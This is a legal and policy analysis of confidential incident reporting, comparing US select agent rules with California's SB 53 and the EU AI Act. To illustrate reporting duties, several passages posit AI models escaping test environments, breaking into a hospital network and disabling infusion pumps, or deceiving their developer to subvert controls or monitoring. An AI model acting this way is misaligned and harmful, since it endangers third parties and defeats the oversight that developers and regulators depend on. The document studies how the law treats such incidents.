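# Confidential incident reporting in frontier AI laws and the select agent precedent

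## What a confidential incident report is

An incident report is an account of an accident, security breach or other failure that an organisation sends to a public authority. The report is confidential if the authority receives it in full but may share it only with named recipients, such as a legislature or the police. In 2002 the US Congress made incident reports both mandatory and confidential for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. California and the European Union have since adopted similar rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Supporters of confidentiality expect organisations to report more often and more honestly when they need not fear publicity. Critics fear that it hides failures from the people who would insist on fixing them.

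### Three duties to report

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government lists because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. They include anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory that wants to possess one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered organisations, including universities, companies and state agencies. Each must immediately report a theft (someone took the material without authority), a loss (the laboratory cannot account for it) or a release. The program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page, which carries the reporting form, defines a release to include a worker's exposure on the job as well as an escape into the open air.

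California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computing power than a threshold set in the statute. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists as critical safety incidents any tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee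 described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt.

In the EU, the duty falls on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These include models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several listed harms, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Deadlines under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice depend on the harm. act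 legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

### Reporting, access and use

Legislators can decide separately whether an organisation must report an incident, who may read the report, and what a reader may do with it. A promise of confidentiality usually determines only who may read the report.

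Under the select agent program, reporting is mandatory and the public cannot obtain the reports, but the government can still act on them, including by investigating the laboratory that reported. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024, and all nine reports went to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* sets penalties of up to $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organisations that break the program's regulations.

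California likewise presents incident reporting as both confidential and a way to inform the public. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to "confidentially submit" reports, and justifies mandatory reporting as a way to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. SB 53 partly reconciles the two aims by exempting the reports from public-records requests and requiring Cal OES to produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027. The state may also send the reports themselves to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities and other state agencies.

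The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice. Even if it does, a regulator can still investigate the facts that the company described.

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as any confidentiality rule, because those rules protect only what is reported. For example, if an AI agent left its test environment and broke into another company's server but injured nobody, the incident might not fit any category in SB 53. The developer would then not have to report it to Cal OES.

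### How a public-records request works

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester can challenge a refusal in court.

Exemption 3 matters most here because it covers records that another statute protects. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, that statute must either leave the agency no discretion about withholding, or set particular criteria for withholding or refer to particular types of material. Any such statute enacted since October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, which makes lawmakers state their intention openly. These provisions can still be controversial. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) singles out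 as particularly controversial one that let the Securities and Exchange Commission withhold certain information obtained from the firms it regulates.

When a requester sues over Exemption 3, judges generally decide only whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it, not whether releasing that record would do harm. A requester seeking a select agent report therefore has little to argue, because the statute bars the listed federal agencies from disclosing any notification of a theft, loss or release under FOIA. Agencies do not invoke the statute often. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* lists 13 uses in fiscal year 2024, a figure that also includes refusals to release registration and security records.

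Exemption 3 generally covers only information that a federal statute protects from disclosure, so SB 53's exemption probably would not protect an incident report that California passed to a federal agency. The agency would need another ground for refusing a FOIA request, such as the protection of commercial secrets.

The state constitution and the California Public Records Act, which dates from 1968, govern access to California's own records. The First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act Primer* says the act covers all state agencies except the Legislature and judicial bodies. According to the California State Association of Counties' *Public Records Act* (2025), which explains the rule for local bodies, an agency has 10 days to respond to a request. ACLU SoCal adds that the agency can take up to 14 more days in unusual circumstances, and that the law requires it to hand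 over the records "promptly" but sets no fixed date.

The act exempts particular categories of record and has a general "catch-all" exemption. It also incorporates several hundred exemptions from other California statutes, including the one in SB 53. The First Amendment Coalition's *CPRA Primer* (2023) notes that an agency may sometimes choose to release records it could lawfully withhold.

### One accident under six rules

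Suppose a technician at a state university tears a glove while handling *Francisella tularensis*, the select agent that causes tularemia, and some of the culture gets into a cut. She takes antibiotics and never falls ill. The university files a Form 3 in which it names the laboratory and the bacterium, describes an unpublished growth method that belongs to a corporate sponsor, and admits that a supervisor had ignored two complaints about that batch of gloves.

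A public-records exemption allows or requires an authority to refuse a request for a document. The select agent exemption covers the whole notification, so a journalist who sends the CDC a FOIA request gets none of it. But the exemption does not stop the technician from calling the journalist, and it gives agencies no authority to withhold the report from Congress. It also does not bind the university, whose own copy falls under state records law.

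A duty of secrecy binds an official personally. A CDC officer under such a duty could not describe the torn glove in an interview or at a conference, whether or not anyone had asked for the document. As long as officials obey it, the duty keeps the accident secret from everyone the law does not permit to know. The EU regime relies on such duties. In the safety chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), signatories recognise that confidentiality obligations continue as far as Union law requires.

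If the law protected only trade secrets, the CDC would black out the sponsor's growth method, chiefly to keep it from competitors, but would release the laboratory's name, the exposure and the ignored complaints. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar approach for AI, in which a safety incident report would describe the hazardous use of a model but omit its architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

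De-identification removes the details that show who reported. Readers of the published account would learn that a worker somewhere tore a glove after a supervisor ignored complaints, while the CDC kept the full version. Kolt and colleagues think this suits reports shared with other developers and outside experts, but they want capable government bodies to receive the names. They concede that readers can sometimes infer a developer's identity from the remaining details. This is likely in a small field. Only eight organisations in the select agent program had approval for maximum-containment laboratories in 2024, so an anonymous account of an accident in one of those laboratories would narrow the source to eight organisations.

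A bar on using a report to punish the reporter does not make the report secret. Officials could read about the gloves, and so could the public unless another rule prevented it, but the agency could not rely on the Form 3 when it sought a fine. A narrow bar protects only the document, so an inspector who found the same complaints in the university's email could still use them. A broader safe harbor protects the university from a penalty for the violation itself. Kolt and colleagues recommend liability safe harbors for AI developers, modeled on environmental and financial regulation.

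Classification restricts information that the government judges would damage national security if released. If the technician's work belonged to a secret military project, officials could classify the report, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know could read it. This would exclude the journalist, other laboratories and most of the civil service. Classification limits access within government more than the other devices do. It applies only to information that the government owns or controls, so a company's alarming account of its own AI model is not automatically classified.

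### Candor, and why a count cannot measure it

Candor here means reporting incidents and reporting them fully, including the facts that embarrass the reporter. The university could fail at the first by deciding that a torn glove is too trivial for a Form 3, or at the second by filing the form the same afternoon without mentioning the supervisor.

Kolt and colleagues list several reasons an AI developer might withhold information: damage to its reputation, legal liability, exposure of commercial secrets, and the suspicion that competitors will withhold theirs. The six devices do not address these equally. A public-records exemption, for example, reduces the risk to reputation but does little to protect the developer from a regulator's fine. Kolt and colleagues also note that a developer that must disclose the results of its safety tests may run fewer rigorous ones. It could then report everything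 it knows and still leave the authority poorly informed.

Counting reports does not by itself show whether a secrecy rule improves candor, because the count depends on both how many releases occur and what share of them laboratories report. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024 but does not know what share of all releases that represents. If laboratories reported 90 percent, about 303 releases occurred, and if they reported 30 percent, 910 did. A higher count the following year could mean more accidents or more honest laboratories. If reports rise after an agency introduces a confidentiality rule, the agency has learned little about candor unless it can also show that the accident rate held steady.

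A second, independent count would help estimate how many releases go unreported. If inspectors went through laboratory logbooks and found 40 exposures, 30 of which matched a Form 3, laboratories would appear to report three quarters of their exposures, and 273 reports would imply about 364 releases. This estimate assumes that exposures in the logbooks are no more likely to produce a Form 3 than those that nobody wrote down. I would be surprised if that were true, since a laboratory that keeps a poor log probably files poor reports too, and the true total would then be higher. The select agent program has some of the information needed for such a check, since it carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Two inspectors general also take confidential tips about select agent work, though the program's annual report mentions only one tip for that year.

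Establishing whether laboratories report fully is harder still. A tally counts a Form 3 that mentions the ignored complaints the same as one that gives a faulty glove as the cause. A detailed form helps a little. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*), and providers must eventually supply a root cause analysis and any connected pattern of near misses. An official can spot an empty field, but detecting a misleading answer requires comparing the report with another account of the same event, such as an inspection, a lawsuit or an employee's complaint. If the report is exempt from public-records requests, only the few people allowed to read it can make that comparison.

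## How select agent incidents are reported and what the public may see

A laboratory sends its report of an accident to either of two federal offices. One is the CDC's Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance in Atlanta. The other is the Division of Agricultural Select Agents and Toxins in Maryland, part of the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The officials best placed to check the laboratory's account work in these offices.

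### From discovery to Form 3

Three similar regulations set the procedure, one each for agents that threaten people, animals and plants. *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, the regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations for agents that threaten people, requires a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss to immediately notify the CDC or APHIS and the appropriate federal, state or local law enforcement agencies. The laboratory must report the incident even if it later finds the material or identifies the thief. It gives notice by telephone, fax or email, and includes the agent's name and strain, the estimated quantity, the estimated time of the theft or loss, the building and room, and the law enforcement agencies it has told or intends to tell.

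Besides a worker's exposure, a reportable release includes any escape past the "primary barriers" of the containment area. Primary barriers are the equipment closest to the pathogen, such as a safety cabinet or an enclosed animal cage. The laboratory must again notify the CDC or APHIS immediately, but this part of the rule does not mention the police. The notice must describe:

- the agent and strain, and the estimated quantity
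- the time and duration of the release
- the room the agent came from and where it went, such as the building or the waste system
- the number of people potentially exposed
- the laboratory's response and the remaining hazards.

Nothing on this list asks why the accident happened.

The regulation requires more reporting than Congress did. The underlying statute, Section 262a of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires notice only of releases outside a facility's biocontainment area. The technician who tore her glove in the earlier example was probably inside that area. If so, her university has to report the accident only because the regulation also covers exposures, and the CDC could presumably narrow that duty without new legislation.

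The animal version of *Notification of theft, loss, or release* covers workplace exposures as well as releases past the primary barriers. The plant version in the Code of Federal Regulations covers only those releases, presumably because crop diseases rarely infect technicians.

The human version does not define "immediately" in hours. It requires a completed Form 3 within seven calendar days but does not specify when those days begin. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3 Guidance*, an older document, counts them from the theft, loss or release. A laboratory that notices a missing vial months later could not meet that deadline, so in such cases the only sensible starting point is discovery. A laboratory that is unsure whether an event qualifies should still send both the notice and the form.

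At a registered laboratory, the "responsible official", who answers for the laboratory's compliance with the regulations, signs Form 3. Unregistered laboratories, such as a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample, use the same form. Oklahoma State University's *Notification for Theft, Loss, Release, or Destruction* sets out a typical internal chain, from the investigator to the responsible official and then to the CDC and the police. In such a chain, the technician's account of the torn glove would reach the government through the responsible official, whose own work the accident might call into question.

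The form, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*, opens with a section on the organisation. The program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3 Guidance Document* tells laboratories to name every agent involved exactly as it appears on the official list. They must also give the strain if known, mark whether the organism is recombinant (contains DNA combined from different sources), and state whether the incident involved a transfer between laboratories. A Form 3 team at the CDC and APHIS helps laboratories with questions about the form.

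Officials can compare a Form 3 with the laboratory's incident response plan. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident response* requires every registered laboratory to keep a written plan for thefts, losses and releases, coordinate it with local emergency responders, run a drill at least once a year, and review the plan after any incident. If the plan requires staff to replace a faulty batch of gloves and the Form 3 describes a worker still wearing gloves from that batch, an inspector can ask about the discrepancy.

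### What has changed since 2024

The reporting rules have changed little since late 2024, but the list of agents they cover has become shorter. In January 2024 the CDC proposed to define the reportable events for the first time, in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). Theft and loss would keep their plain meanings, but a release would include:

- any incident that exposes a worker, an animal or a plant
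- a failure of containment equipment that probably let the agent out
- a failure of safety procedures that probably put the agent outside containment
- any failure or breach of protective equipment in the presence of a select agent.

The item on protective equipment would make some near misses reportable. If the technician's glove had torn while she was handling the culture but nothing had touched her skin, the university could argue under the present rule that there was no exposure to report. Under the proposed definition, it would have to file a Form 3.

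In December 2024 the CDC finalised only its changes to the list of agents and left the other proposals to a separate rulemaking. Those proposals included amendments to the incident response rule, which its official text still lacked in August 2026. The definitions therefore probably remain proposals too, as does the plan to add eFSAP, the Federal Select Agent Program's online system, to the reporting methods in the regulation. The program already has registered laboratories report through eFSAP.

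The shorter list makes incident counts harder to compare across years. The Department of Agriculture's companion rule in the Federal Register (2024), effective 16 January 2025, removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause fever in people and disease in livestock. During the consultation, one commenter told the CDC that clinical laboratories reported more *Brucella* infections among their workers than any other kind, and warned that hospitals would probably stop reporting exposures once it left the list. The CDC replied that the disease seldom kills or spreads between people, and that doctors readily recognise and treat it. That may justify the change, but a fall in reported releases after January 2025 could come partly from the shorter list, so it would not by itself show that laboratories had become safer.

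According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a September 2026 notice, the CDC also wants anyone who holds a select agent without registration or an exemption to report it immediately, and is introducing a Form 6 for such discoveries. An obvious example is a vial forgotten in a freezer. Finding one is not clearly a theft, loss or release, which affects secrecy as well as reporting.

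### Who else learns of an incident

A laboratory reports a theft or loss directly to the police. After a release, state and local health authorities rely on the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the CDC, to notify them. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to take action to do so if the Secretary finds that the release threatens public health or safety. The Secretary must also notify other relevant federal authorities and, "if necessary", other people, including the public.

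The federal statute sets no deadline for officials to decide whether a release poses a threat. If they conclude that it does not, the statute does not require them to tell the county health department about it. The laboratory's own response plan or state law may still require the laboratory to call the department.

Overlap agents are agents that threaten both people and animals. When a laboratory reports a release of one outside its biocontainment area, the Secretary must promptly inform the Secretary of Agriculture, whether or not the release seems dangerous.

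### What federal agencies must withhold

The public-records exemption, in subsection (h) of section 262a, lists five kinds of record that certain federal agencies may not disclose under FOIA. Congress passed it in 2002, mainly as a security measure, and made it effective from 24 April 1996, the date of an earlier anti-terrorism law under which the department had issued select agent regulations. The exemption therefore also covers records from the six years before it passed.

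| Record | What the agency must withhold | Must it first find that disclosure would cause danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and transfer documents | The whole document. Information derived from it only where it identifies a particular holder, the holder's location or the agent the holder has | No |
| National database of holders and other compilations | The database. Other compilations only where they disclose site-specific registration or transfer information | No |
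| Security measures | Only the portions of a record that disclose measures specific to a site or transfer | No |
| Notifications of theft, loss or release | The whole notification | No |
| Inspection reports and evaluations | Only the portions that identify a particular holder, the holder's location or the agent the holder has | Yes |

The exemption protects a lab's own report of an accident more fully than an inspector's report of the same accident. Suppose the CDC receives the university's Form 3 about the torn glove and then sends an inspector, who records that a supervisor ignored two complaints. A journalist who requests both documents gets nothing from Form 3, however harmless its contents. Under this subsection, the CDC can black out the university's name, its location and the name of the bacterium in the inspection report only if it determines that disclosing them would endanger public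 health or safety. The passage about the supervisor contains none of these details, so the journalist should get it unless another FOIA exemption applies.

A laboratory's own reports are therefore better protected from disclosure than the government's findings about it. This is consistent with a wish to encourage reporting, but it also means that the public can sometimes learn what an inspector found without being able to check whether the laboratory had reported it.

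The law is less clear on whether agency memos and letters about an incident are protected. The item on registration documents expressly covers information "derived therefrom", but the item on notifications has no such phrase. Read literally, a "notification of a release" does not include a CDC letter telling the university to retrain its staff, even if a release prompted the letter. The CDC could still black out details that fall under another item, such as site-specific security measures, and might argue that a passage copied from Form 3 remains protected.

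The proposed Form 6 raises a similar problem. A report that someone has discovered an unregistered vial does not clearly count as a notification of theft, loss or release, or as registration or transfer paperwork. Unless Congress amends the statute, the CDC may need another legal basis for withholding these reports from the public.

The Department of Agriculture has a parallel statute, *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins* (7 U.S.C. 8401). Its exemption has the same five items, with small differences. It also covers permits issued before 12 June 2002, and it lets officials withhold inspection reports if disclosure would endanger animal or plant health, or animal or plant products. Officials could therefore withhold the location of a laboratory that holds a crop disease even if the disease could not make anyone ill.

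### Where the exemption stops

The exemption applies by name to the Departments of Health and Human Services, Justice, Agriculture and Transportation. Any federal agency that receives protected information from one of them must also withhold it, as must any agency that is registered or has a registered component. An agency that funds select agent work must do the same if a registered laboratory sends it the information. A requester therefore gains little by asking the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, for a report that the CDC has refused to release.

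Every agency on this list is federal. The statute counts state and local governments among the "persons" who may register, but not among the agencies that must withhold records. State law therefore governs a city police department's note of a call about a missing vial, as well as a state university's copy of its Form 3. The gap is sizeable. The Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report classed 36 percent of the 230 registered organisations as academic and 29 percent as non-federal government bodies, or about 150 in total. The academic share, however, includes private universities, which state records laws generally do not cover.

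The CDC's 2024 proposal would set a general retention period of three years for records made under the regulations. A reporter who learned of an accident five years after it happened might find that even a public university had lawfully thrown the file away.

The exemption also applies only to disclosure under FOIA, so it does not forbid the department to warn the public about a release, which another part of the same statute may require. The U.S. Code preserves access for Congress and for anyone entitled to the information under another federal law or a treaty. A worker who sued in federal court could presumably still seek the report through the court's rules on evidence.

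Other FOIA exemptions still apply. If the CDC could not show that naming a laboratory in an inspection report would cause danger, it might still remove an employee's name on privacy grounds. The statute also largely preserves agencies' duty to disclose summary and statistical information. Its examples include statistics on registrations and inspections but not on thefts, losses or releases, although the program publishes annual totals for those.

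Few figures exist on how often agencies use the exemption. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)* lists 25 uses, 20 by the Department of Health and Human Services and five by the Department of Defense, based on agencies' FOIA reports for 2008 and 2009. But that citation covers only the item on security measures, so the count does not show how many incident reports agencies refused to release. The Sunshine in Government initiative, a coalition of journalism and transparency groups that compiled the data, found that some agencies cited a law without naming the section, so the 25 may leave out some refusals.

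The Justice Department's count for fiscal year 2024 covers more kinds of record, so comparing the two counts would not reveal a trend. Refusal counts also leave out requests that nobody sent, and a journalist who knows that the CDC must refuse a request for a Form 3 has little reason to send one.

### What Congress receives

Congress gets more information than the public does, though for most laboratories it gets only a summary. Each year the Secretary must send the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce a report summarising the number and nature of the thefts, losses and releases that laboratories reported in the preceding fiscal year. Until December 2022 the statute required only this summary. It now also requires the Secretary to describe the department's response, including any corrective action plans it demanded, and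 any gaps in how consistently laboratories follow safety and security practices.

The 2022 amendment requires faster reporting of incidents at federal laboratories. The Secretary must notify the same two committees within 72 hours of receiving a report of a release, loss or theft at one of them. The notice names the laboratory and describes the circumstances. Within another 14 days, the Secretary must tell the committees what the department has done or plans to do to limit any threat and prevent similar events.

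The Secretary of Defense must also report military incidents to the congressional defense committees. The U.S. Code's *Congressional notification of biological select agent and toxin theft, loss, or release* gives the Secretary 45 days to do so after a laboratory files a covered report with the CDC or APHIS.

Only 13 percent of registered organisations in 2024 were federal. Section 262a requires no notice to Congress of an individual accident at a university or company, so Congress might see the torn glove only as one of several hundred releases in an annual total. A committee can ask for the Form 3, and the exemption gives the department no ground to refuse, but the committee must first know that there was an accident.

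Section 262a neither requires the Secretary to publish the yearly report nor forbids the committees from publishing it. The 72-hour notices must avoid compromising national security, but the statute sets no general rule of secrecy for the members who read them.

### Penalties for silence, and for what a report reveals

A laboratory that fails to report violates the select agent regulations and faces the civil penalties described earlier, on top of any others the law provides. The same penalties apply to any other violation of the regulations, such as failing to train staff or follow the safety plan.

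Reporting an accident does not protect the laboratory from a penalty for what caused it. Section 262a contains no safe harbor, does not reduce the fine for a laboratory that reports promptly, and does not stop officials from using Form 3 to start an inspection or support a finding of violation. Congress expects reports to lead to corrective action, since it asks the Secretary to list the resulting plans. But an accident is not necessarily a violation, so a laboratory that followed every rule and still had a glove tear has little to fear from an honest report.

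A laboratory that did break a rule has a harder choice, because reporting the accident may lead to a fine for the violation, but hiding it risks that fine and a second one for failing to report. Suppose each fine is $500,000, the maximum for an organisation, and the government imposes both if it discovers a hidden accident. If it fines one in five laboratories that report a violation, reporting costs $100,000 on average. Hiding the accident costs more than that on average only if the chance of discovery exceeds 10 percent. If the government fined every laboratory that reported, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

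The public-records exemption does not affect this calculation, because it leaves the fines unchanged. An agency could encourage more laboratories at fault to report, without keeping the reports secret, by fining fewer of those that come forward or by inspecting more often so that concealment becomes riskier.

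## California's exemption and the rules elsewhere in the United States

California also fines companies that fail to report and exempts their reports from public-records requests, but it requires far fewer reports. A select agent laboratory must report every exposure, even if nobody falls ill, whereas an AI developer does not have to report most events unless somebody has died or been injured.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

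SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model or starts to train one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's figure, and includes the computing power that goes into later changes to the model. It defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
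| Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | A single incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property damage or losses above $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

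The injury requirement applies to both theft of the weights and loss of control. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES unless it led to an injury.

Catastrophic harm counts only if it comes about because the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward the billion-dollar threshold. On the more natural reading, the harm itself must pass the threshold, so an autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million but injured nobody would fall short. A regulator might argue, however,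 that a smaller harm from the same kind of risk is enough.

Only the deception category covers events that hurt nobody. Suppose an unreleased model, while doing routine programming for its developer, breaks into a hospital's network and stops several infusion pumps. If a patient is injured, the developer probably has to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, although SB 53 does not define "loss of control". If nurses restart the pumps before anyone is hurt, the developer has to report the incident only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

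### What the developer must file, and when

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code sets out the reporting procedure. A report must include:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it had a connection with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use by the company itself.

Select agent laboratories must report much more than SB 53 requires of developers. SB 53's list omits the model's name, the number of people hurt, the cause and the remedy. The developer in the hospital example could probably satisfy it in one paragraph. Cal OES could ask for more, because the four items are only the minimum for its reporting system, but it is unclear whether a developer would break the law by leaving the extra questions blank.

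The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A developer still investigating whether the model caused the patient's injury could argue that it has not yet discovered one. The 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury may go to the police. The statute does not specify whether this warning replaces the report to Cal OES, so a careful developer would send both.

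A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. If it works out in the sixth week why the model attacked the hospital, it need not report the explanation. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule may deter a developer from inventing a cause, but it does not require the developer to report a cause it discovers later.

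Members of the public can report incidents through the same system. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. An outsider may also struggle to supply the required information. A nurse at the hospital could describe what happened to the pumps but would have no way of knowing that the intruder was an AI model, let alone one that its developer was using internally.

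A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general may sue to collect it. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

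A developer that reports an incident gets no safe harbor, as under the select agent program. The attorney general may use a report about the hospital to ask whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. Large developers must write and follow such a framework, and violating it carries the same maximum penalty as failing to report.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the model had been working under a military contract that forbade the company to discuss the project with outsiders, the company might not have to tell California about the hospital.

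### The exemption in subdivision (f)

Subdivision (f) of the same section exempts three classes of document from the California Public Records Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to Cal OES
- reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large developers must summarise for Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- reports that certain employees make under the act's whistleblower provisions.

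The exemption covers whole documents, not just passages that contain trade secrets, and no official has to find that releasing a report would do harm. A journalist who asked Cal OES for the report about the hospital would have no right to any of it, including the date. In court, the journalist could argue that the document fell outside the three classes, but showing that its release would be harmless would not help.

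Under California's constitution, a law that limits public access must state the interest it protects. When the Legislature passed this law, it made a single finding for all the reports, citing public safety and the response to incidents. It wrote that the documents "may contain" dangerous information, which allows for the possibility that many do not.

SB 53 permits less secrecy for the documents that developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Legislature could have required Cal OES to treat incident reports the same way.

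The California exemption is weaker in one respect than the federal one for select agents. The select agent statute forbids disclosure under FOIA, whereas SB 53 only makes a report exempt, and California agencies may sometimes release exempt records. Cal OES could therefore probably publish an incident report unless another law, such as trade secret law, prevented it.

Cal OES has less freedom with reports about internal use. It must limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. The rule appears beside the provision on risk assessments, which suggests that the Legislature had those in mind. But read literally, it also covers an incident report like the one about the hospital, since that model was working inside the company. Incidents of this kind, which outsiders are the least likely to notice independently, would then be subject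 to the strictest limits on access.

The exemption may not cover reports that a developer makes voluntarily. Subdivision (f) protects "a report of a critical safety incident". If nurses restart the pumps and the developer volunteers an account of the near miss, a requester could argue that no critical safety incident occurred and that the exemption therefore doesn't apply. Cal OES would then have to rely on another ground, such as the catch-all exemption, which requires it to show that the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the interest in releasing it. A developer worried about publicity is therefore safest if it reports only what the law requires.

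The exemption for employee reports protects individuals as well as companies. It covers reports from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The act protects these employees from retaliation for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If these reports were public, a company might easily work out which member of a small safety team had written one.

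### Sharing reports within government

Officials have more freedom to share reports with one another. Under subdivision (e), the attorney general or Cal OES may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. In doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They only have to weigh these risks, so they may still send the Legislature a report containing a trade secret if they think legislators need it.

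They may also send nothing. The select agent statute requires notice to Congress within 72 hours of a report from a federal laboratory, but SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the Legislature about individual incidents. SB 53's list of recipients also omits local governments, other states and foreign regulators. If the hospital were in Nevada, California could tell federal officials about the model, but subdivision (e) does not expressly let it tell Nevada officials.

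Subdivision (e) does not mention assessments of risk from internal use either. This omission and the need-to-know rule suggest that these assessments should normally stay inside Cal OES. Legislators may therefore read about an incident without learning whether the developer had warned Cal OES of the danger months earlier.

The law is unclear about copies held outside Cal OES. Subdivision (f) exempts the report without limiting the exemption to Cal OES's copy, so another state agency could probably refuse to release its copy too. But the Public Records Act does not cover the Legislature, and SB 53 has no rule for a copy that a legislator receives. The exemption probably would not protect a copy held by the federal government either.

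### The yearly report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised and aggregated report each year. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish the report, but subdivision (f) does not exempt it from disclosure, so a member of the public should be able to obtain a copy.

Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that federal or state law prohibits it from disclosing. Here officials cannot decide that the public's interest outweighs a trade secret. The public safety exception could also cover a good deal. An explanation of how the model got into the hospital's network would help other hospitals defend themselves, but might also help an attacker.

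The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office does not have to review tips from the public, so the total might never include an incident that a nurse reported but the developer did not.

A small number of incidents will limit what the report can contain. If Cal OES reviewed 40 incidents in a year, it could break them down by type and by whether they involved internal use without revealing much about any one company. If it reviewed only one, almost any detail beyond the total might identify the developer, especially if newspapers had already covered the event.

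Cal OES does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received, and there seems to be no public record of it refusing a request for them. This is weak evidence about how the system is working, because the law requires no figures before 2027 and defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the true number could be zero. Journalists might learn more by asking for any log that Cal OES keeps of incoming reports. A log is not itself a submitted report, so subdivision (f) does not clearly cover it.

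A separate annual report, also due from 2027, will summarise the employee reports that the attorney general has reviewed. If employees described several incidents while developers reported none, legislators would have some reason to ask whether companies were complying, even though both documents would be anonymous.

### What the exemption does not reach

The Public Records Act does not cover a private developer's logs, emails and internal reviews, so a journalist cannot use the act to obtain them. But if the injured patient sued, the patient's lawyers could demand those records before trial. The developer could object that they contained trade secrets, or ask the judge to limit who could read them. It could not rely on subdivision (f), which provides an exemption only from the Public Records Act.

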